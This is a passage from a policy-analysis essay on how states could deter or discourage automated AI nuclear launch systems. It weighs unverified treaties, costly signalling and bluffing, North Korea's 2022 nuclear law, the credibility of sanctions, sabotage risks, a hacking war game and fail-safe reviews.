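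Even a ban on automated launch that worked perfectly could miss the greater danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, suggests in *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) that the most serious risks may come from AI shaping what commanders believe, rather than from AI having direct authority over the weapons. In the imagined inspection, this danger lies in the warning computers that the state kept secret. Inspectors could examine those too, but they would then learn how the state detects an attack and perhaps how to blind it.

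### A treaty without verification

Schwartz and Horowitz want a treaty and matching domestic laws even if nobody can verify compliance, because a formal commitment would make the consequences of a breach more serious.

A treaty without inspections does little to improve the chance of detecting a violation, but it could make other states more willing to impose a penalty and persuade more of them to take part. Suppose outside intelligence has a 20% chance of detecting a violation and a 2% chance of producing a false accusation. With a 50% chance of punishment and a penalty of 40, the deterrence formula gives an expected extra penalty of 3.6 for violating the ban. If a treaty raised the chance of punishment to 70% and the penalty to 50, the expected extra penalty would rise by 75% to 6.3, which is still too small to outweigh a gain of 10.

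Unverified treaties have a mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, ran an enormous secret weapons program. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, has done better. Vaynman and Volpe explain that American officials accepted it without inspections because they thought their own intelligence would reveal a Soviet bomb in orbit. A hidden launch program, like a secret laboratory, would be much harder to detect than a satellite.

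The Outer Space Treaty also helps other countries respond to a suspected violation. In April 2024, after the United States had accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, the UN Security Council voted on a resolution reaffirming the ban. Thirteen of its 15 members supported it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Countries that could not judge the American intelligence could still vote to uphold a rule they had already accepted. The veto did some harm to Russia's diplomatic standing, but there is no sign that Russia gave up the weapon.

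States that obeyed an unverified ban on automated launch would give up very little. If one country secretly built a biological weapon, others might feel exposed without one. But a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike doesn't need an automated launch system to counter a rival's. If a rival cheated, the country would face a greater risk of accidental war, but automating its own forces would only add to that risk. This is probably the best argument for signing a treaty that others might break.

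Domestic law might make a breach more likely to be detected, which the treaty alone would not, as well as making its consequences worse. An engineer ordered to remove the last human decision could refuse the order as illegal or report it to a legislator. But that depends on courts, legislators and journalists who can act against the government's wishes, and the countries where they can are the least likely to automate. In Russia, China or North Korea, an engineer who exposed a nuclear secret could expect a long prison sentence or worse.

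A treaty could also do some harm. Governments might become less watchful because they assumed the problem was solved, or accuse each other of violations that none of them could prove or disprove. They might also spend years negotiating a ban on something few leaders want to do. In the commentary for AI Frontiers, Singer argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to promise human control because neither would ever have considered giving it up. If that is true of most leaders, a treaty would change little but should be fairly easy to sign.

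Ratifying a ban would be harder. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. Senators have often opposed arms-control agreements by arguing that the other side could cheat undetected, and even supporters of this treaty would have to admit that was possible.

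## Whose claims about such a system can be believed?

Inspectors and intelligence agencies could check only part of a nuclear command system, so governments would have to judge the rest partly from what other governments say. A state might claim to have an automated nuclear launch system in order to frighten its rivals, or it might deny having one that it has built. Other states might threaten sanctions they don't intend to impose.

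### Two ways to make a signal costly

A claim alone is weak evidence, because a liar can make the same claim as someone telling the truth. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their claims more credible. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money at the outset that they can't recover whether or not they fight, for example by mobilising troops.

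Suppose a leader would lose 12 units by fighting for an ally and nothing by abandoning it. If the leader promises to fight but would lose only 8 by breaking the promise, abandoning the ally is still the better choice. If breaking the promise would mean losing 15, the leader would rather fight, and a rival who knows this should believe the promise. Mobilisation persuades by showing how much the leader values the ally. If mobilising means giving up 8 units, a leader who values the ally at only 5 won't do it, so a leader who mobilises must value the ally at more than 5.

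In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon admits that his model does not explain why real leaders sometimes bluff. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to *Untied Hands*, argues that leaders seldom tie their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to back out.

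An automated launch system could commit a leader more firmly than any promise, but it can only influence people who know about it. If a driver in a game of chicken has blacked-out windows and announces over the radio that he has removed his steering wheel, the other driver can't see whether it's true.

### What a builder gains by telling

In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, on which Thomas Schelling advised, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but it has not told anyone. After a rogue American general orders an attack, the Soviet ambassador reveals the machine. Dr. Strangelove points out that a secret deterrent is useless, while another American general dismisses the machine as "an obvious commie trick". Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, take both reactions seriously, since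 a state can't deter anyone with a weapon it hides but may not be believed if it describes the weapon without proof.

Some weapons also stop working once the enemy understands them. Green and Long cite East German intelligence reports of Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The United States kept it quiet because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. The machine in the film, by contrast, would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it.

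A real automated launch system would fall somewhere in between. Its owner could reveal that it existed, but an enemy who learned its launch rule, radio links and sensor sites might jam it or feed it false data. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more likely to disclose a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. By that reasoning, a state with many backup channels could talk about its system more safely than a state that relied on one vulnerable bunker, although the latter would probably fear decapitation more.

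States can sometimes avoid this choice by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked but planting false information about the details. This would be harder with automated launch, because the detail outsiders need is whether a human approves the order. A missile that fires promptly in an exercise looks the same whether an officer or a program launched it.

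A government that wants to use the system for blackmail has to announce it. A government that wants only to guarantee retaliation can keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, but a secret system can't deter an attack that kills the government's leaders.

### Why a state might bluff

A state can get the coercive benefit of an automated launch system by announcing one, without the danger of an accident that comes with building it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this gives states a reason to announce systems they don't have. If rivals believed the lie, the state would gain as much leverage as one that had built the system.

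Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several factors that could make a claim about an automated launch system more believable. AI has advanced enough for automated launch to seem technically possible. A leader who is losing a war may look desperate enough to try it, and an autocrat who distrusts the armed forces has an obvious motive. Leaders can also stake their reputations on a public statement, send a private message or demonstrate the system. The target may also have its own evidence from informants or intercepted communications.

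Most of what makes a leader's claim to have such a system believable would also make a bluff believable. A leader who is losing a war has as much reason to lie about a system as to build one, and technical progress makes true and false claims equally plausible. Concern for reputation should deter some leaders from lying, but this lie would be hard to expose. If the target backs down, it never learns whether the system existed. If the target defies the threat and nothing happens, the leader can claim to have switched the system off at the last moment. Intelligence is better evidence because it could help distinguish a real system from a bluff, as could a demonstration that outsiders were able to follow closely.

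History is another reason to doubt such claims. Reiter's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025) concludes that no state, including the one that built Perimeter, has ever given a computer the power to start a war. The 2026 reports of an automatic mode in Perimeter may complicate that conclusion, though a mode that nobody has switched on doesn't commit anyone to launching.

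Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a reasonable chance that the machine is real might be enough for blackmail to work. A state could even prefer to stay vague, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. That seems right in principle, but their experiments presented the system as confirmed, so they can't show how quickly the effect weakens as doubt grows.

### North Korea's 2022 law

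North Korea has come closest to announcing such a system. Under a September 2022 law, if an attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads this as a warning to the United States and South Korea that killing Kim Jong Un would not stop the retaliation. The two countries have simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises.

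A launch made "automatically" might be ordered by people rather than a computer. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* considered whether Kim would hand launch authority to lower commanders, and warned that this could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation. There may also be no special arrangement. Outsiders can't readily tell which is true, because the missiles and bunkers could look the same in every case.

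The law is a weak signal by Fearon's standards. The assembly passed it unanimously, according to IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, so it did Kim no political harm. Davenport calls the legislature largely symbolic and doubts that the law would restrain the government if circumstances changed. The law also contains a promise not to share nuclear technology, which Davenport finds hard to reconcile with North Korea's record of helping other countries. Cheong Seong-chang of the Sejong Institute, a South Korean think tank, said in a report carried by SpaceWar that Kim doesn't need a law to launch a nuclear strike, and that this one serves to justify a strike by disclosing the principles beforehand.

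North Korea has since moved nuclear command into its constitution. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes the revision, which sets out command-and-control protocols, as a sign of a long-term commitment to nuclear weapons. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the full text appeared only in November 2026, although the assembly had approved it in March. North Korea had kept its constitution offline since March 2024, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026). Outsiders can't check a constitutional rule any more easily than an ordinary law, though it may look more permanent.

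The threat to retaliate if Kim is killed may still deter a strike fairly well, because it doesn't depend on a machine. An American official considering a strike has to worry that someone, such as a surviving general, might retaliate. But the point of automating nuclear blackmail is to convince the target that no person can still decide against launching. A vague law can therefore help deter a strike on Kim without making blackmail much more believable.

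North Korea's 2022 nuclear law would also have been hard to judge under a sanctions policy. If states had already promised to punish anyone who announced an automated system, they would have had to decide whether "automatically" in the law meant that a computer or an officer would order the launch. North Korea could have claimed whichever meaning suited it.

### How to make a sanctions threat believable

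States that threaten sanctions have a credibility problem too. Reiter quotes Schelling's advice to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat. That advice suits cases where everyone can see what happened, but when the evidence is poor, discretion lets a government avoid punishing an innocent state.

A speech is the quickest way to threaten sanctions and leaves the president the most discretion. In 1954 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened nuclear retaliation even for minor aggression against American allies, and critics doubted the threat because carrying it out would have been suicidal. Imposing sanctions would do the United States far less harm, so a speech threatening them is easier to believe. But few voters would punish a president for failing to impose them over suspected software, and the next president could ignore the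 speech.

A joint allied declaration would be harder to drop quietly. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to institutions, which can work either as commitments or as costly signals. A declaration could be a little of both. Governments that spent a year negotiating it and made concessions to one another would have shown that they cared, and any that backed out would be embarrassed in front of the others.

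Allies would probably still leave themselves a way out of imposing sanctions. Reiter argues that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough for members to stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. Even NATO's Article 5 commits each member only to "such action as it deems necessary". A sanctions declaration might likewise promise "appropriate measures", which could mean almost nothing. Allies could make the declaration firmer by naming the penalties and the standard of evidence in advance. They would still have to agree that the evidence met the standard, which took NATO years in the case of Russia's 9M729 missile.

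A law that triggers sanctions automatically is the most believable of the three, although Congress could still amend it. Congress amended the law that imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan within two months of their nuclear tests. That law at least had a clear trigger, because scientists in many countries could detect a nuclear explosion. A law triggered by an intelligence assessment would be much riskier.

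In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, one source led to accusations against 30 builders and 95 innocent states. If governments carried out half of their threats, they would punish about 15 builders and 48 innocent states. A law that raised the rate to 90% would lead them to punish about 27 builders and 86 innocent states. It would deter more states by raising the expected extra penalty for building from 10 to 18, but most of the additional states punished would be innocent.

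A better law might treat public announcements differently from secret evidence. It could impose sanctions automatically when a government announced an automated launch system, because proving the announcement would not require exposing an informant. Leaders could still decide how to respond to intelligence reports.

The threatening states could also sink costs by finding other suppliers for goods they now buy from the likely target, or by setting up a fund to compensate allies that lost trade. Such preparations cost money whether or not anyone builds a system, and they make the sanctions cheaper to impose later. They also don't force anyone to act on weak evidence. This may be the most practical way to strengthen the threat, though it would take years and the target might see it as preparation for a wider economic conflict.

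### The trouble with denials

Other governments can learn almost nothing from a state's denial that it has an automated launch system, because a state without one and a state hiding one to avoid sanctions would both deny it. Opening a command post to inspectors is more persuasive, but a state with a second, hidden launch channel could do the same.

An innocent state would need to set itself apart by doing something that would be a much greater sacrifice for a guilty one. It could rebuild its silos so that a crew had to fit a part by hand before each launch. A state that wanted automatic retaliation would lose a great deal by doing this. But an innocent government might also refuse if it feared that its crews would not survive an attack long enough to fit the parts. The states best able to prove their innocence are probably those with secure forces, and few people would suspect those states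 anyway.

A detailed denial is more useful than a flat one because it gives others something to disprove. Russia, for example, stated a range limit for its 9M729 missile, and a Ukrainian report of a much longer flight later contradicted it. A government could state how many people must approve a launch and what happens if they lose contact with the capital. If a defector later contradicted those details, the lie would be easier to show. However, exposing a lie this way would take time, and an innocent state might have to reveal information that helped an attacker.

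Some governments that have not built an automated launch system may not want to prove it. A leader who fears assassination is better protected if rivals suspect that a machine would retaliate, and without a real machine there is no risk of a computer error. Sanctions imposed on suspicion would penalize this ambiguity. That could help if it encouraged a clear denial, but the government would still need a way to make others believe it.

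If the United States accused Russia or China of building an automated launch system, the accused country could ask for proof that the United States had none. American officials could offer little beyond policy documents, laws and perhaps a limited tour.

### Punishing announcements

No state has faced a penalty for announcing an automated launch system, so the effects of such a penalty have to be reasoned out without direct evidence. Suppose the penalty is again 40 units and other states impose it half the time, whether the system is announced or discovered. A state that announces its system then faces an expected penalty of 20 units. If other states have a 20% chance of discovering a secret system, a state that hides one faces an expected penalty of only 4 units.

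Suppose also that a successful threat is worth 10 to a blackmailer with a real system and 12 to one who is bluffing, because the bluffer avoids the risk of accidents. A government that fears a decapitation strike gains 10 from assured retaliation, and another 5 if its enemies know about it, since that may discourage them from attacking.

| Government | Value of announcing | Value of keeping quiet | Best choice |
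|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer with a real system | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 − 4 = −4 | Does not build |
| Bluffer with no system | 12 − 20 = −8 | 0 | Says nothing |
| Government that fears decapitation | 15 − 20 = −5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Builds in secret |

All three would announce a system if there were no penalty. The penalty makes the blackmailer and the bluffer give up, but the frightened government still builds its system and stops talking about it. That system could still mistake a false alarm for an attack. Rivals would also not know which actions might set it off, which is roughly what goes wrong in *Dr. Strangelove*. Holmes adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. For an automated launch system, this could mean firing by mistake.

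Other states might offer a lighter penalty to governments that admit to having a system. In this example, that penalty would have to exceed 10 to deter the blackmailer but stay below 9 for the frightened government to prefer honesty, so no single penalty can do both. If the chance of discovering a secret system rose above 25%, hiding it would become less attractive and a suitable penalty would exist. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 35% to deter the bluffer too. Exempting private disclosures wouldn't solve the problem, because a blackmailer can make threats in private.

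Penalising a state that bluffs about having an automated launch system is easier to defend than penalising one on weak intelligence, because the bluffing state made the claim itself. But a leader who admits to bluffing may not be believed, and can't easily prove that the system never existed. The sanctions should therefore end when the leader publicly withdraws the threat, which anyone can check. A state that had built a system could withdraw the threat and keep the system, so this rule would do more to prevent blackmail than accidents.

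The penalty could also change how people interpret the announcements that leaders still make. Accepting heavy sanctions to make the threat suggests that a leader is determined, but it doesn't show that the machine is real. In the example, an expected penalty of 11 would stop the real blackmailer but not the bluffer, so a government hearing an announcement would have more reason to suspect a bluff.

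Researchers could test some of this by repeating the British survey experiments with a scenario in which intelligence agencies are unsure whether the system exists, and varying whether Russia has already been sanctioned for announcing it. If the sanctions made the threat more frightening, they would partly help the blackmailers they were meant to stop. Researchers could also run war games in which players lead a vulnerable state and only some face a penalty for announcing a system, then count how many in each group build one in secret.

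India hid its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests more carefully after its 1995 preparations were exposed. This offers a little evidence for the worry that penalties would drive programmes into hiding, though India was avoiding pressure before a test rather than a penalty for talking about one. Soviet records on why the leadership kept Perimeter secret would be more useful. If officials worried mainly about sabotage, a penalty for announcements might have made little difference. If they worried about how other governments would react, the risk of driving a defensive system into secrecy would look more serious.

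## What other costs could be threatened, and can the motive be reduced?

Governments that doubt sanctions would work could threaten to isolate the builder diplomatically, deny it technology, deploy more weapons of their own or sabotage its launch system. Sabotage is the most dangerous of these options, because a state that fears a strike on its leadership may respond to an attack on its command network by automating its launches. Governments could also try to make such a system less worth having.

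The table gives rough judgments of the four penalties.

| Penalty | Harm to the builder | Is the threat believable? | Added danger of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic isolation | Small | Yes, because it is cheap | Small, unless it cuts off contact in a crisis |
| Technology export controls | Very small for a fixed-rule system | Yes | Small |
| Matching military deployments | Moderate, but slow | Fairly, if the forces have other uses | Moderate to high |
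| Cyber or physical sabotage | Possibly large | Doubtful | High |

Like sanctions, these penalties depend on detection. Export controls are a partial exception, since governments can restrict sales to every likely builder before any of them starts.

### Isolation, export controls and deployments

Diplomatic isolation could mean shutting the builder out of summits, sending its ambassadors home or condemning it at the United Nations. Its main advantage is that almost any country can take part, including the many that trade too little with Russia or China to threaten them with sanctions. But nuclear-armed states have already put up with considerable isolation. Russia lost its place in the G8 in 2014 after seizing Crimea but did not give the territory back. Park (2026), in *Kim Yo Jong slams IAEA critics*, reports that Kim Jong Un's sister dismissed international criticism in September by calling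 North Korea's nuclear status "absolute". North Korea also has powerful friends. Han describes its treaty with Russia as a de facto military alliance and thinks Beijing regards North Korea's arsenal as a useful counterweight to the United States.

Export controls would do even less, since a program that follows fixed rules needs neither foreign help nor special hardware. Controls on advanced chips might slow down a machine-learning system, but a state that automated anyway could end up with software that is worse at telling a real attack from a false alarm, which would make everyone less safe.

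Matching deployments have worked at least once. In 1979 NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its new SS-20 missiles. The first arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out, but four years later both sides agreed in the INF Treaty to eliminate these missiles. However, NATO could count SS-20s by satellite and had its own missiles to trade for them. It would be harder to trade missiles for the removal of software, which satellites can't see.

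The deployment also frightened Soviet leaders, who thought the new Pershing II missiles could destroy their command posts within minutes. Soviet engineers were already developing Perimeter, but the Pershings strengthened the case for it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a working paper by Schwartz and Horowitz, describes VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly data that fitted their fears. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

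A threat to respond by building another automated launch system would be hard to believe because doing so would only add to the risk of accidental war.

### Sabotage and the fear of decapitation

Bombing the command bunker of a nuclear-armed state would be an act of war, and the state's leader might take it for the start of a larger attack. Few governments would believe a threat to do this over suspected automated launch software.

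Iran is a recent, though imperfect, example of how force can affect a government's motives. American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (Bennett, 2026) notes that the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, with unusually good intelligence on where Iranian leaders were, and that the government survived. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026) reports that Iran has since begun to abandon its 2,000-kilometre limit on missile range and may also drop its religious ruling against weapons of mass destruction. Isfahani's article is an opinion piece arguing for taking Iran's intentions seriously, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to automate. Still, a ruler elsewhere who watched the strikes could reasonably conclude that retaliation should not depend on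 their own survival.

Cyberattacks could alarm states other than their target, though they may look like a milder option. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* cites reports that the United States infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile systems and made tests fail. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, examines American plans to use cyberattacks to disable enemy missiles before launch. Unlike interceptors, which are used after a missile takes off, cyberattacks usually require hackers to break into the enemy's network long beforehand. Rivals also can't count hidden malicious code and estimate what it could stop, as they can with interceptors. Futter expects that Russia and China would assume such code could be used against them, even if the United States meant it only for North Korea. Russia might then keep more missiles on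 high alert, and China might reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In a crisis, commanders who suspected that their weapons were about to stop working would feel pressure to "use them or lose them".

Even spying on a command network can cause this fear, because the target may mistake it for sabotage. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that spying and sabotage require much the same access, and that the Stuxnet attack on Iran began as reconnaissance.

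Sabotage also makes a poor threat, because revealing enough detail to make it believable would let the builder fix the weakness. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem, and it is most dangerous in a crisis. A government that has secretly disabled its rival's missiles thinks it can safely stand firm, but the rival may do the same because it doesn't know its missiles won't work. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) concludes that such operations undermine deterrence and make war more likely. Lindsay thinks the worst pairing is a small nuclear power with weak cyber defences facing a strong one with good hackers, such as North Korea facing the United States. North Korea is also among the states with most reason to fear decapitation.

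### Hacking in a war game

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best evidence on how people react to this kind of threat. It reports a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams learned that they could hack the neighbour's nuclear command network and cut off its ability to launch. Others learned that the neighbour could do this to them, a third group learned both, and a control group learned neither. In the more severe of two scenarios, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

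Futter's worry about early use did not come true in the game. No team that was vulnerable to hacking but unable to hack its neighbour used nuclear weapons, even in the severe scenario, and these teams were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. Many players said that being vulnerable had made them more careful. Every team that used nuclear weapons could hack its neighbour. Among the teams that could hack, 21% of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. The teams that could hack seem to have been overconfident. They had received the same warnings about uncertainty as the vulnerable teams, but most of them used the hack, often together with plans for conventional strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

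Some of the vulnerable teams decided to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or to a machine, so that a hack could not prevent retaliation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons if a cyberattack on the command network succeeded, even without a nuclear attack, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order.

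Schneider and colleagues quote these plans without reporting how many teams chose automation, so we can't tell from the game how common the reaction would be. They also made the hack far more powerful than a real one would probably be, and real leaders might hesitate longer than players in a three-hour game. Even so, the players had no particular interest in automated launch until they learned that their command network was vulnerable.

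A threat of sabotage can therefore raise G, the builder's gain, as well as C, the penalty. Suppose a government would gain 12 from an automated system, and sanctions produce an expected extra penalty of 10, so it builds. Adding a threat of sabotage raises the expected penalty to 15, which would be enough to deter it if the gain stayed at 12. But if the threat also makes the government more afraid of decapitation and raises its gain to 16, it still builds, and it now believes a rival is inside its command network.

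Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews research that has found little sign that past cyber operations made crises more violent. Very few known cases involve nuclear command, though, so this research is only mildly reassuring. Schneider considers false data more dangerous than an attack that shuts down a command centre, because operators who stop trusting their screens may make a fatal mistake.

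### Stronger second-strike forces

Measures that reduce the gain from automating can work even if nobody would ever detect the system. Suppose again that a state building in secret would face an expected penalty of only 4 because its chance of discovery is low. It builds if its gain is 10, but not if something lowers the gain to 3, even though other states are no better at finding the system.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces. Nikita Lalwani explains in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the number of warheads matters less than how many would survive an attack. A country that keeps all its missiles in silos may have to launch within minutes or lose them, which makes a fast, automated launch system attractive. Submarines hidden at sea would let it wait, investigate a warning and retaliate days later.

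Surviving missiles are not enough, however, if everyone who could order their launch is dead. In Britain, each prime minister writes sealed letters to the country's submarine commanders, to be opened if the government has been destroyed. Other countries name successors or keep command posts in the air. Schneider recommends many small command centres with several links between them, so that no single attack can disable the network. Such a network costs more and is slower to run than a centralised one, and a dictator might also dislike it because it gives more people the means to launch.

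The recommendation would change least in the United States, Britain and France, which can follow it most easily, because they already have submarines at sea and little temptation to automate. The temptation is greater in countries whose forces are more vulnerable, such as North Korea, but the United States would not welcome better North Korean submarines, even if they made Kim less likely to automate retaliation. Stronger forces would not remove the motive for blackmail either, as Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge when they limit the benefit to "defensive purposes".

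A rival may see the same modernisation as preparation for a first strike. A new missile that can survive an attack may also be accurate enough to destroy the other side's silos, and missile defences that protect a command centre could also stop a weakened enemy's retaliation. Su and colleagues warn that a state which fears being left behind may automate more of its nuclear forces, diversify them or prepare to launch on warning. American modernisation could therefore make the United States less likely to automate and Russia or China more likely to.

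Extra communication links, deeper bunkers and trained successors help a country retaliate but do very little to help it strike first. They therefore alarm rivals less than more accurate missiles and better tracking of enemy submarines, which are useful mainly for attack. A government that wants to discourage automation abroad should spend its money on communications, bunkers and training successors, and might even welcome similar spending by its rivals.

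### Restraint, time and internal reviews

States could reduce the fear of decapitation more directly by promising not to attack a rival's command system. Futter proposes that nuclear-armed states discuss a moratorium on cyberattacks against each other's nuclear weapons and command networks, but admits that it would be hard to verify. India and Pakistan signed a related agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. That agreement covers reactors and fuel plants but not command posts.

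Such a promise would address a real grievance. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, a 2022 news report, links North Korea's law to South Korea's "Kill Chain" plan, which calls for striking the North's weapons and command system first if an attack seems imminent. Kim cited the plan himself. *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response* (Reddy, 2026) reports that North Korea was still complaining in September 2026, this time about closer work between the United States and South Korea on countering weapons of mass destruction.

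But South Korea developed Kill Chain because it feared a nuclear attack, and giving it up would mean losing what it regards as a way to prevent one. Kim would also have little reason to believe that the promise would survive the first day of a war. The war game suggests that hacking would be just as hard to renounce, since about 30% of the teams that had not been given a hack wrote one into their plans for the severe scenario. A moratorium would require each side to detect intrusions into its own network and work out who was responsible, though it would not depend on detecting automated launch systems.

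Giving leaders more time to decide would weaken a different motive, the wish to respond faster than people can. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A country that does not intend to fire before enemy warheads land gains little from a machine that decides in seconds. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests using AI to give leaders more time to make accurate decisions. That is sensible, but the Irregular Warfare Center observes that military AI is currently shortening the time between alert and response. Extra time also would not reduce the motive to automate for a leader who expects to die in the first strike.

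A state can adopt that kind of policy alone. It can also carry out fail-safe reviews without a treaty or inspection. In these reviews, independent experts periodically check a country's nuclear systems for ways that weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without permission. The idea comes from an American review completed in 1992, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out such reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of the safeguards involved, including coded locks on weapons and a rule that no one person can launch them.

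NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that fail-safe reviews must now cover AI. Reviewers of older systems could assume that engineers could test a system thoroughly and that it would behave as designed, which may not be true of AI. NTI also shares Lin's doubts about a human in the loop who relies on AI for the assessment.

Reviews would probably help most where nobody intends to automate. A military could drift towards automatic launch through a series of upgrades, each removing a small delay, and a good reviewer would notice. But a leader who wants a machine to retaliate can ignore the reviewers or never appoint them. Safeguards can even strengthen the motive to automate. Lindsay describes the old dilemma that nuclear weapons must always work when a leader orders their use and must never work otherwise. Locks and two-person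 rules reduce the chance of an unauthorised launch, but a leader who fears decapitation may worry that they will also prevent retaliation. Futter thinks the United States and Russia have tended to put readiness ahead of protection against unauthorised launches.

### Would offers reward threats?

States could also offer a potential builder something for keeping humans in control, such as relief from existing sanctions. It may seem that a reward avoids the problem of detection, but it doesn't. Let R be the value of the reward and r the chance that other states deliver it to a government they believe is complying. A builder still collects the reward unless others discover its system, while an innocent government loses it if they accuse it wrongly. The condition for deterrence becomes:

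q × (d − f) × C + r × (d − f) × R > G

A reward therefore adds no more deterrence than a penalty of the same size and likelihood. If the chance of discovery is 20% and the false accusation rate is 2%, a reward of 40 that other states deliver half the time adds only 3.6. Rewards may still be easier to agree on than penalties, and they don't frighten the recipient.

The usual objection to paying a government not to build a dangerous system is that it gives governments a reason to threaten to build one. The objection is particularly strong here because bluffing about an automated launch system is easy and hard to expose. Other governments would notice the payment and might make the same threat. Relief from existing sanctions would also be a poor reward, since easing those on Russia would mean giving up pressure over the war in Ukraine in return for a promise about launch software.

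Reciprocal limits avoid much of this problem if governments offer them to everyone before anyone makes a threat. Chatham House suggests extending the understanding between Biden and Xi to the other nuclear-armed states. Each would accept the same rule, so none would gain more by behaving badly. This offer might even suit North Korea, which refuses to discuss giving up its weapons but could keep them under a rule about who launches them. The United States would then have to negotiate with North Korea as a nuclear power, which it has long avoided.

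The larger powers are not close to such a deal either. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired that February. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals.
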